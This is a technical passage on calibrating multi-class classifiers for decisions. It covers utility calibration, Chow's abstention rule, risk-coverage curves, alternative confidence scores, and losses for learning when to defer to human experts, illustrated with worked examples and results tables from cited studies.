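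The linear family contains infinitely many utilities. A sample roughly proportional to the number of options is enough to estimate the error of every utility accurately, but the hardness results of Gopalan and colleagues suggest that finding the utility with the largest error takes too long. Hegazy and colleagues therefore draw utilities at random and report how the errors are distributed.

### Recalibration ranked by payoff

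They applied this to a vision transformer on ImageNet's thousand categories. The table's last column shows the worst error over all classwise and top-K utilities. "Patching" is their recalibration method, which repeatedly finds the utility with the worst error and corrects the predictions for it.

| Recalibration | Brier score | Classwise error, binned | Confidence error, binned | Utility calibration error |
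|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.000247 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature | 0.216 | 0.000150 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.000155 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Dirichlet | 0.213 | 0.000135 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic | 0.228 | 0.000112 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.000156 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

In Hegazy and colleagues' table, vector scaling and isotonic regression made the Brier score slightly worse, although they write that every method improved it. Patching has the lowest utility calibration error, which is what it optimises. Dirichlet calibration's error is nearly as low, although it doesn't optimise for it, and it has the best Brier score. Of the five methods, isotonic regression has the lowest classwise error but the highest utility calibration error, so a bank that chose by classwise error could end up with poor payoff estimates for shortlists. Before recalibration,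 the utility calibration error was larger than the binned confidence error, which suggests that users relying on a shortlist of several options were served worst.

The order of the methods changed again on 1,500 randomly drawn utilities from each of the rank and linear families. Vector scaling was the best method for rank utilities and the worst of the recalibration methods for linear ones. Even on a single model and dataset, then, the method that leaves a model best calibrated for its users depends on their payoffs. Random payoffs for a thousand categories don't describe any real user, so a developer with a particular application should put its own payoffs into the formula.

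### Overconfidence as overstated payoff

For a given decision, a model is overconfident if its predictions lead the user to expect a higher payoff than the user receives. Utility calibration error ignores the sign of this gap, so an analyst also has to check which payoff is higher. The table applies this definition to the bank's decision whether to let the model answer "billing", with losses in the original units and a loss of 2 for abstaining.

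| Prediction | True shares | Confidence minus accuracy | Expected loss of answering | True loss of answering | Bank's choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | 0 | 1.30 | 3.10 | answer | abstain |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.37 | answer | answer |
| (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.85 | abstain | answer |

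The first row has no ordinary overconfidence, yet its true loss from answering is the highest of the three. In the middle row the model overstates the payoff, but the expected and true losses are both below 2, so the bank's choice stays the same. In the last row the model is overconfident about billing by ten percentage points, but it overstates the chance of fraud even more. This makes it underconfident for this decision, and the bank abstains when it should let the model answer.

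The last row also shows that checking only the payoffs the bank receives can miss needless abstentions. When the bank abstains, it expects to lose 2 and does lose 2, so this check reveals no error, even though the bank loses 1.15 more per message than it would by letting the model answer. To find needless abstentions, the analyst has to compute what answering would have paid on every labelled case, including those where the bank abstained.

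## Abstaining at a fixed cost

The simplest abstention problem has only two costs. Every wrong answer costs 1, whichever options are involved, and abstaining costs b. If option k has probability p_k, answering k has an expected loss of 1 − p_k. The best answer is therefore the top option, whose expected loss is 1 minus the confidence, and abstaining beats it only if b is smaller still. The model should answer when

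$$\text{confidence} \ge 1 - b$$

and abstain otherwise. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied character-recognition systems in the 1950s and published a general account of the trade-off in 1970. If b is 0.2, the model needs a confidence of 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the vector is (0.8, 0.2, 0) or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Confidence is never below 1/K with K options, so abstaining never pays if b is above 1 − 1/K. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that can differ from case to case, so a message that is expensive to delay gets a lower threshold.

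The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with b = 0.2 it doesn't matter whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Overconfidence therefore does harm only when it lifts a case over the threshold. For the bank messages with a confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.90, the model answers if b is at least 0.03, but it should answer only if b is at least 0.10. The decision is wrong only for values of b in between, where the extra loss per message is 0.10 − b, which is at most 0.07.

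### A calibrated confidence that picks the wrong cases

Confidence calibration is the kind of calibration that matches this family of losses, yet it doesn't guarantee good abstention. Recall the model that always has a confidence of 0.6, and is right for 20 percent of the patients it assigns to disease 1 and all of those it assigns to disease 2. With b = 0.5, Chow's rule has the model answer for everyone:

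$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.40$$

Abstaining whenever the model names disease 1 would lose less:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25$$

The user of Chow's rule expected to lose 0.40 and did. Zhao and colleagues' no-regret guarantee also holds, because no rule from this family of losses treats the two diseases differently.

Two methods reduce the loss to 0.25. The first recalibrates each named disease separately, which changes the confidences to 0.2 and 1.0 and lets Chow's rule work with its usual threshold. The second keeps the confidences and gives each option its own threshold, here above 0.6 for disease 1 and below 0.6 for disease 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes the second method. Both methods need enough labelled cases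 for each option.

If a model is top-label calibrated, Chow's rule is the best way for a user who sees only the named option and its confidence to decide whether to accept the answer. But a model can be top-label calibrated even when a different answer would be better, as in the earlier example of the model that always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

### Five scores for ranking cases

Many systems rank cases by something other than confidence and abstain on the lowest-ranked ones. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists the usual alternatives. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The top log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability to the second highest, which equals the gap between the two largest logits. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is low when a few options hold most of the probability. Log-ratio geometry provides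 another possible score, the Aitchison distance between the prediction and the uniform vector, which represents complete ignorance.

Suppose b = 0.47, so the model needs a confidence of 0.53, and suppose its probabilities are correct in three cases:

- A: (0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01)
- B: (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16)
- C: (0.50, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001)

The model should answer A, with an expected loss of 0.45, and abstain on B and C, where answering would lose 0.50.

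| Score | A | B | C | Most certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A, then B and C |
| Margin | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.002 | B, A, C |
| Top log-ratio | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.004 | B, A, C |
| Entropy (low is certain) | 0.78 | 1.24 | 0.71 | C, A, B |
| Aitchison distance from uniform | 3.9 | 1.0 | 6.2 | C, A, B |

Only confidence puts A first. With any of the other four scores, a threshold that lets the model answer A also lets it answer B or C. The margin and the top log-ratio put B first because none of its other three options is close to the leading one, although one of those three is right half the time. Entropy and the Aitchison distance put C first because two of its options are almost ruled out, but the remaining two are nearly equally likely. The Aitchison distance ranks A above B, as Chow's rule does, but most of that distance comes from the two probabilities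 of 0.01, which have almost no effect on the chance of error.

With two options, all five scores rank cases in the same order. With more than two, confidence is the best score if the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally bad. Real models' probabilities aren't correct, so which score works best is partly an empirical question.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the risk as well. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every threshold. To summarise the curve in one number, analysts use the area under it, or AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N cases, sorted from the highest score to the lowest:

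$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

where R₍ᵢ₎ is the error rate among the first i cases. If five sorted answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the five error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is 0.20.

A perfect ranking would put both errors last, for an AURC of 0.13. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this minimum so that a model isn't penalised twice for being inaccurate. The excess here is 0.07. Abstaining at random leaves the expected error rate at 40 percent at any coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random abstention as its baseline.

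The area averages over all levels of coverage, while a user with a fixed cost needs only one point on the curve, the one that minimises

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{risk} + b \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

In the five-case example with b = 0.3, answering only the first two cases gives the lowest average loss, 0.18 per case. Cattelan and Silva note that when two curves cross, each model is better at some levels of coverage, which the area under each curve doesn't show. A user who can't assign a loss to abstaining can instead set a maximum risk and look for the greatest coverage within it. On ImageNet, one network Cattelan and Silva examined could achieve a 2 percent error rate at 36 percent coverage, and another could do so at 62 percent.

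Changing the scores without reordering the cases leaves the curve unchanged, so recalibration can correct the probabilities without making the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration can still matter a great deal at a fixed cost, because it determines the user's position on the curve. Suppose half of the cases have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other half have a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.65. With b = 0.2, the model answers everything and loses 0.225 per case, more than the 0.2 it would lose by always abstaining. After recalibration to 0.90 and 0.65, it abstains on the second half and loses 0.15 per case.

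In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a model's curve falls short of a perfect ranking's at each level of coverage. They attribute the gap to five causes: outcomes that are inherently unpredictable, a model too weak for the task, a poor ranking, too few test cases, and practical problems such as a change in the data. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging reorders the cases.

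Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration for abstention. Binning gives many cases the same score, so the choice among them is arbitrary, and they cite a 2024 study in which all three methods made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The advice suits a user who must refuse a fixed number of cases, but it is too general for a user with a fixed cost of abstaining, because the two-patient model needs a correction that treats options differently, as vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration do.

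With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the order of examples by confidence, so curves from models with different temperatures aren't directly comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) has this problem because it uses five-fold cross-validation, which trains and recalibrates five versions of a model on different parts of the data. Pooling their test predictions mixes confidences from five temperatures, and the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average area under the five separate curves.

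### When log-ratios rank better than confidence

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), Liang, Peng and Sun argue for the top log-ratio because its ranking, unlike the ranking by confidence, doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. They prove that as all logits grow by the same factor, the ranking by confidence approaches the ranking by top log-ratio. For instance, doubling the log-ratios of A and B raises their confidences to 0.62 and 0.75, which ranks B above A. A model whose log-ratios are twice as long as they should be would therefore refuse A instead of B, and the right temperature would correct this error.

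They tested the scores on several strong classifiers of the time. The figures below show, for three of these classifiers, the percentage of answered cases that were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage up to the one stated. The test data come from the same source as the training data.

| Classifier and data | Coverage up to | Confidence | Entropy | Top log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet photographs | 100% | 3.38 | 4.04 | 2.39 |
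| EVA, ImageNet photographs | 10% | 3.20 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| FLYP, wildlife photographs | 100% | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| FLYP, wildlife photographs | 10% | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| LISA, Amazon reviews | 100% | 12.3 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| LISA, Amazon reviews | 10% | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

Among the tenth of photographs where EVA's confidence was highest, about 3 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with less than 0.2 percent among the tenth with the highest top log-ratio. On the other two datasets the scores performed about equally well. When Liang and colleagues added photographs of things outside EVA's thousand categories, which EVA can only get wrong, the average error over the top tenth was 13.1 percent when ranked by confidence and 1.0 percent when ranked by the top log-ratio.

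Cattelan and Silva found the same kind of failure in many of 84 ImageNet classifiers. One accurate network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below a 5 percent error rate at any coverage, because some of its mistakes were among its most confident answers. Their best remedy subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their overall size, and takes the largest:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k\, (z_k - \bar z)}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p}$$

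The analyst chooses the exponent p using held-out cases. At p = 2, the denominator is the Aitchison distance from the uniform vector, so the score depends only on the direction of the log-ratio vector. Using this score cut a normalised version of AURC by up to 62 percent, with at most one labelled image per category for tuning. After tuning, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2 percent error rate at 55 percent coverage.

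This quantity built from log-ratios gives a measured gain, but the gain comes from correcting bad probabilities. On A, B and C, whose probabilities are correct by assumption, the normalised score with p = 2 is 0.53, 0.86 and 0.50, so it ranks B first and does worse than plain confidence. Someone choosing a score should compare the curves on held-out cases and keep plain confidence unless another score clearly beats it.

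### A Fisher–Rao score for virus particles

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) uses the geometry of the simplex for both recalibration and abstention. It applies them to quality control in gene therapy. Adeno-associated viruses carry genetic material into a patient's cells, and a manufacturer must know whether a particle is empty or carries single-stranded or double-stranded DNA. A neural network classifies each particle from an electrical signal as the particle passes through a tiny pore. It misclassified 52 of 310 test particles, or 16.8 percent.

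The first stage recalibrates the additive log-ratios with a matrix A and a shift b:

$$\text{alr}(q) = A\,\text{alr}(p) + b$$

A penalty keeps the map close to one that changes nothing. The second stage gives each recalibrated vector q a reliability score based on its Fisher–Rao distance from the corner e of the simplex that stands for certainty in the top option:

$$R = \exp\bigl(-\lambda\, d_F(q, e)\bigr)$$

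With λ = 1, the system refers a particle to an expert if R is below 0.4451. It referred 107 of the 310 particles (34.5 percent), including 37 of the 51 it still misclassified after recalibration (72.5 percent). It misclassified 14 of the 203 particles it didn't refer, an error rate of 6.9 percent. Das and colleagues call this deferral, but they don't count the expert's own errors, so the result is about abstaining.

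The other 70 referred particles already had the right label. The 107 referrals avoided 37 errors, so they were worthwhile if each referral cost less than 0.35 of an error.

The geometry makes no difference to which particles the system refers. The corner e has a 1 for the top option and 0 elsewhere, so only one term survives in the Fisher–Rao distance:

$$d_F(q, e) = 2\arccos\sqrt{q_{\text{top}}}$$

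This depends only on the confidence and falls steadily as the confidence rises. R therefore orders the cases exactly as confidence does, and R ≥ 0.4451 means a confidence of at least 0.845, so the second stage is Chow's rule with b = 0.155. Das and colleagues give this formula themselves. As a check, they report that confidence and entropy separate right from wrong answers about as well as R does, with an AUC of about 0.80 for all three scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

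They conjecture that a threshold on R is optimal because the odds of being right rise with R. Since R is a function of confidence, this assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which depends on the model and not on the geometry. Even if accuracy does rise with confidence, the threshold is optimal only among rules that use confidence alone.

The recalibration stage also had little effect on abstention. Das and colleagues compared five versions of the probabilities, referring 34.5 percent of cases each time. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

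| Recalibration | Errors in all 310 | Referred | Left | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 37 | 15 | 0.797 | 0.016 |
| Temperature | 52 | 38 | 14 | 0.797 | 0.022 |
| Platt, one option at a time | 48 | 34 | 14 | 0.778 | 0.021 |
| Isotonic | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.784 | 0.034 |
| Log-ratio map | 51 | 37 | 14 | 0.801 | 0.022 |

Every version leaves 14 or 15 errors. Das and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from referring uncertain cases and not from any particular recalibration, and the counts support this. The 6.9 percent is uncertain, since the error rate in five-fold cross-validation was 7.1 percent with a standard deviation of 5.5.

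The log-ratio map lowered the log loss from 0.425 to 0.410, while ECE rose from 0.016 to 0.022. The two measures depend on different parts of the probability vector. The network had predicted single-stranded DNA too rarely, and the map gave that option more probability. This lowered the log loss on those particles from 0.72 to 0.54 and raised it slightly on the other two kinds. ECE uses only the confidence, which rose a little for right answers and hardly changed for wrong ones. The mean confidences in the paper imply that average overconfidence rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points, nearly all of the ECE before and after the map. With 310 cases, though, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 2 points.

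Das and colleagues apparently fitted the map and the threshold on the same 1,241 signals used to train the network. A network's confidence on its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. This may be why the map raised the confidence of a network that was already slightly overconfident, and why a threshold meant to hold errors to 5 percent allowed 6.9 percent.

### Cases that share a prediction but not a risk

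The two-patient model could improve by taking account of the option it names. Sometimes, though, even the whole prediction vector doesn't show which cases are risky. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group of patients a 60 percent chance of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20 percent of the other subgroup do. If the subgroups are equally large, the prediction is canonically calibrated and no recalibration can separate them.

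Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting loss grouping loss. It is the part of refinement loss that better use of the available information could remove:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average squared distance between each case's true probabilities and their average over all cases with the same prediction. In the cancer example, each subgroup is 0.4 away from the average on both options, so the grouping loss is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. Adding the irreducible loss of 0.16 gives the model's Brier score of 0.48. With b = 0.5, the model answers "cancer" for everyone, and its average loss is 0.40. Someone who could tell the subgroups apart would answer "no cancer" for the second, which would reduce the average loss to 0.10.

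The true probabilities of single cases are unknown, but a lower bound on grouping loss can still be estimated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues did this for fifteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They took cases with similar confidence, used a decision tree to split them by the network's internal representation, and compared the accuracy of the parts. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same categories. Isotonic recalibration made one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, calibrated overall, but it stayed strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in the other. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics that were new to it and none on the five it had trained on.

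These tests group cases by confidence alone, so some of the measured loss may come from differences between the named options, as with the two diseases. Reducing the rest requires a score that uses more than the prediction vector. Rabanser and Papernot suggest testing for this remaining loss by training a second model to predict, from the input, whether the first one is right. If it does this better than the first model's confidence on new cases, its scores provide a better ranking.

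### When errors cost different amounts

Chow's argument still works when the loss ℓ(y, k) depends on the true option y and the answer k. The model should give the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if even that is more than b. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) and Liang and colleagues both state the rule in this general form:

$$\text{answer if}\quad \min_k \sum_{y} p_y\, \ell(y, k) \le b$$

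The sum includes every entry in the vector, so the lower-ranked options matter again. The bank's costs are still 10 for missing a fraud report, 1 for confusing billing with password and 2 for abstaining. Wrongly labelling a message as fraud now has a cost of 4, because the bank then freezes the customer's account.

| Prediction (billing, password, fraud) | Answer "billing" | Answer "password" | Answer "fraud" | Abstain |
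|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The model should answer "billing" for the first message and abstain on the second. If the loss from freezing an account by mistake were only 2.5, "fraud" would be the best answer for the second message, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, even though fraud is half as likely as billing.

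With the original costs, answering "billing" is at least as good as abstaining when

$$p_{\text{fraud}} \le \frac{1 + p_{\text{billing}}}{9}$$

When the probability of billing is at least 0.8, the condition always holds, because too little probability is left for fraud. At 0.6, the probability of fraud can be at most about 0.18. The bank can rely on confidence alone for its most certain billing messages, but it needs an accurate probability of fraud for the others. The limit on fraud is a straight line in the triangle of predictions, and no threshold on confidence, entropy or Aitchison distance reproduces it.

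Researchers have tested unequal costs much less. Rabanser and Papernot, as well as Liang and colleagues, experiment only with equal costs and leave unequal ones to future work. For users who know that their costs differ but not by how much, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) offers a method for two options that sets limits on how many cases the model may reject and then maximises AUC. The user doesn't have to specify the costs, but choosing the limits sets them indirectly.

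## Deferring to a person whose skill depends on the case

A bank that abstains on a message takes a known loss, but if it defers to a person, its loss depends on how often that person is wrong about messages of that kind.

Let Y be the true option for case x and M the person's answer. Suppose every wrong final answer has a loss of 1, whoever gives it, and asking the person costs c. The model's best answer then has an expected loss of 1 minus the probability of the most likely option, and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − P(M = Y | x) + c. Deferring is better when

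$$P(M = Y \mid x) - c \;>\; \max_k P(Y = k \mid x)$$

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that no rule makes fewer errors than this one when there is no penalty for asking the person, and notes that a penalty is easy to add. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) points out that Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's accuracy is a known constant.

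### Why the whole vector matters

The model's confidence estimates the right side of the rule. The left side also requires knowledge of the person. The simplest assumption is that the person recognises option k with a fixed probability s_k, whatever else is true of the case. Then

$$P(M = Y \mid x) = \sum_k p_k\, s_k$$

Suppose training raises the share of fraud reports that the bank's clerk recognises from 10 to 20 percent, while the shares for billing and password stay at 70 and 90 percent. For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the clerk's chance of being right is now 0.42 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.71, compared with the model's 0.6, so the bank should defer if asking costs less than 0.11. For (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the clerk's chance is only 0.57, so the bank should still keep the model's answer.

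With free asking, the bank should defer a message labelled "billing" when

$$p_{\text{password}} > \frac{5\,p_{\text{billing}} - 2}{7}$$

As with unequal losses, no threshold on confidence reproduces this boundary. The condition can't hold when the billing probability is above 0.75, so the bank should keep the model's answer in those cases.

Ordinary overconfidence can also lead the bank to the wrong decision. If the true shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model doubles every log-ratio, it predicts (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The clerk's accuracy implied by this prediction is 0.73, which is below 0.78, so the bank keeps the model's answer. That answer is right 60 percent of the time, while the clerk would have been right 71 percent of the time. If the model instead predicts (0.66, 0.33, 0.01), the bank still correctly defers to the clerk.

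When errors have different losses, the bank also needs to know which mistakes the clerk makes. The earlier example used losses of 10 for a missed fraud report, 1 for confusing billing with password, 4 for a false fraud label and 2 for abstaining. If the clerk never raises a false fraud alarm, deferring on (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has an expected loss of 0.18 + 0.01 + 2.40 = 2.59. This is lower than the 2.8 for the model's best answer, "fraud", but higher than the 2 for abstaining.

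### Deferral on the six cases

The six-case model that passed the top-label and classwise checks leads to poor decisions about when to defer. Suppose a person recognises the three options with probabilities (0.5, 0.9, 0.15), and asking them carries no penalty.

| Case | Model's confidence | Person's implied accuracy | Choice | Model's true accuracy | Person's true accuracy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
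| 1 | 0.55 | 0.530 | keep | 0.55 | 0.643 | defer |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.568 | defer | 0.55 | 0.568 | defer |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.588 | defer | 0.35 | 0.648 | defer |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.570 | defer | 0.45 | 0.458 | defer |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.533 | defer | 0.45 | 0.533 | defer |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.513 | defer | 0.65 | 0.453 | keep |

The rule's predicted accuracy for the team is 55.3 percent, but the team is right only 53.5 percent of the time. Using the true shares could raise that to 58.3 percent. Sending every case to the person would give 55.0 percent, so following the model's probabilities is worse than ignoring them. The person's average implied accuracy is also 55.0 percent, which matches their true average, so comparing averages over all cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

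### The calibration that deferral needs

The person's implied accuracy is a linear utility, with payoff s_k when option k is true, so an analyst can check it using the utility calibration of Hegazy and colleagues. Across all cases where the vector implies that the person is right with probability a, the person should be right in a fraction a of them. This is calibration along the direction s, and the six-case model fails it. In case 1, the implied accuracy is 0.53, but the person's true accuracy is 0.64.

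Calibrating the person's implied accuracy and the model's confidence separately still isn't enough. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half, and it is right at those rates. The person's implied accuracy is always 0.7, but the person is right 90 percent of the time in the first half and 50 percent in the second. Both numbers are calibrated, since the person is right 70 percent of the time overall. But the bank uses the model's answer in the first half and defers to the person in the second, which is the wrong choice in both. The team is right 65 percent of the time, whereas the opposite choices would make it right 75 percent of the time.

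The decision depends on the difference between the two numbers, so that difference is what has to be calibrated. Write c(X) for the model's top option and

$$D(X) = \sum_k p_k(X)\, s_k \;-\; \max_k p_k(X)$$

for the predicted gain from deferring. The requirement is

$$E\bigl[\,s_Y - \mathbf{1}\{Y = c(X)\} \;\big|\; D(X) = d\,\bigr] = d$$

If this holds, deferring whenever D exceeds the cost of asking is the best rule for someone who sees only D. Canonical calibration implies it for every possible s, but the converse fails. Suppose that, in the bank example, the model predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the true shares are (0.53, 0.25, 0.22). The clerk is right 64 percent of the time instead of the predicted 71, and the model 53 percent instead of 60. The gain from deferring is 0.11 either way, so the bank makes the right choice but overestimates the team's accuracy. To prevent that, the predicted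 accuracy of whoever answers must also be calibrated.

Since D is one number per case, the sample needed to test it doesn't grow rapidly with the number of options. An analyst who has the clerk's answers to labelled messages can replace s_Y with 1 when the clerk was right and 0 otherwise. This also tests the assumed skills, but a new test is needed for each new clerk.

### Training a model to defer

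The alternative to a table of skills is to learn the person's accuracy directly from the case. Learning to defer uses training cases for which the developer has both the true option y and the person's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag add an extra option, "defer", to the K real ones. The network computes K + 1 scores, and a softmax turns them into q₁, …, q_K and q_defer. The loss is

$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}\{m = y\}\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

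The second term rewards deferral only when the person was right. Let α be the person's true chance of being right about a case. On average, the loss gives weight P(Y = k | x) to each −log q_k and weight α to −log q_defer. These weights add up to 1 + α, and the loss is lowest when the q's are proportional to them:

$$q_k = \frac{P(Y = k \mid x)}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

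For the message with true probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = 0.71, the ideal outputs are about 0.35, 0.18 and 0.06 for the subjects and 0.42 for deferral. The largest score gives the right decision, which here is to defer. Losses with this property are called consistent, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first consistent one for deferral with more than two options.

Recovering the person's accuracy means inverting the last formula:

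$$\hat\alpha = \frac{q_{\text{defer}}}{1 - q_{\text{defer}}}$$

q_defer should be at most 0.5, the value for a person who is always right, but a softmax can output anything up to 1. An output of 0.55 gives the person a 1.22 estimated probability of being right, which is impossible. Smaller errors are also magnified. For example, an output of 0.47 instead of 0.415 raises the estimate from 0.71 to 0.89. If asking the person carries no penalty, these errors needn't change the decision, since it depends only on which score is highest. They matter once there is a penalty for asking or someone has to ration the person's time.

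In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75 percent of the time on five CIFAR-10 categories and 20 percent of the time on the others. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 for 39.4 percent of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the estimates had an ECE of 7.58 percent and were still overconfident about the expert.

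Their repair trains K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions. With φ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), the loss is

$$L = \varphi(g_y) + \sum_{k \neq y} \varphi(-g_k) + \begin{cases} \varphi(g_{\text{defer}}) & \text{if } m = y \\ \varphi(-g_{\text{defer}}) & \text{if } m \neq y \end{cases}$$

The estimated accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−g_defer)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This lowered the ECE to 3.01 percent. On skin-lesion photographs, where the simulated expert also had patient data that the classifier lacked, the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's errors fell from 26.7 to 8.0. However, the K option probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, so they don't form a prediction vector.

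Cao and colleagues trace the invalid estimates to something other than softmax. They prove that any consistent loss of this form runs into them if it treats "defer" symmetrically with the real options. The real options have to share a total of 1, while the person's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of them. Their asymmetric version applies an ordinary softmax to the K options and estimates the person's accuracy as

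$$\hat\alpha = \frac{e^{g_{\text{defer}}}}{e^{g_{\text{defer}}} + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} e^{g_k}}$$

The top option's probability has the same form, with g_top in place of g_defer, so the larger score always has the larger probability. Comparing α̂ with the confidence therefore gives the same decision as comparing the scores. The training loss adds the log loss for the true option to the log loss for whether the person was right.

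The table compares the three losses on CIFAR-100 and on two datasets with real human labels. CIFAR-100 uses a simulated expert who is right 75 percent of the time on sixty categories and guesses on the rest. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Loss | Team's errors | Cases the model keeps | ECE of person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 24.1 | 60.3 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-versus-all | 22.8 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
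| CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric softmax | 22.5 | 92.6 | 5.6 |
| Hate speech | Softmax | 8.7 | 70.2 | 4.0 |
| Hate speech | One-versus-all | 9.6 | 77.2 | 1.7 |
| Hate speech | Asymmetric softmax | 8.1 | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-16H | Softmax | 15.1 | 26.4 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet-16H | One-versus-all | 14.2 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet-16H | Asymmetric softmax | 12.6 | 39.5 | 8.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the system trained with the original softmax loss sent 40 percent of the images to the expert, while the one trained with the asymmetric version sent 7 percent and made slightly fewer errors. Better calibration probably explains only part of this difference, because each loss also trains a different classifier. On hate speech, the system trained with the one-versus-all loss had a much lower ECE than the one trained with the original loss but made more errors.

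### Several people

When several people are available, the best rule finds the person with the highest accuracy minus cost and defers to them if that difference exceeds the model's confidence. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends both the softmax and the one-versus-all losses to this setting. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also covers adding the deferral step to an already trained classifier.

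The softmax loss works less well as more experts are added. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training case gets seven times its normal weight when six of eight experts are right on it. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy ones, where the choice between model and expert isn't close. Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert avoids this problem, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a rare specialist may never get a case.

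Their own loss separates the two tasks completely. A softmax gives the option probabilities p, and each of the J experts has an independent estimate u_j of being right:

$$L = -\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl[t_j \log u_j + (1 - t_j)\log(1 - u_j)\bigr]$$

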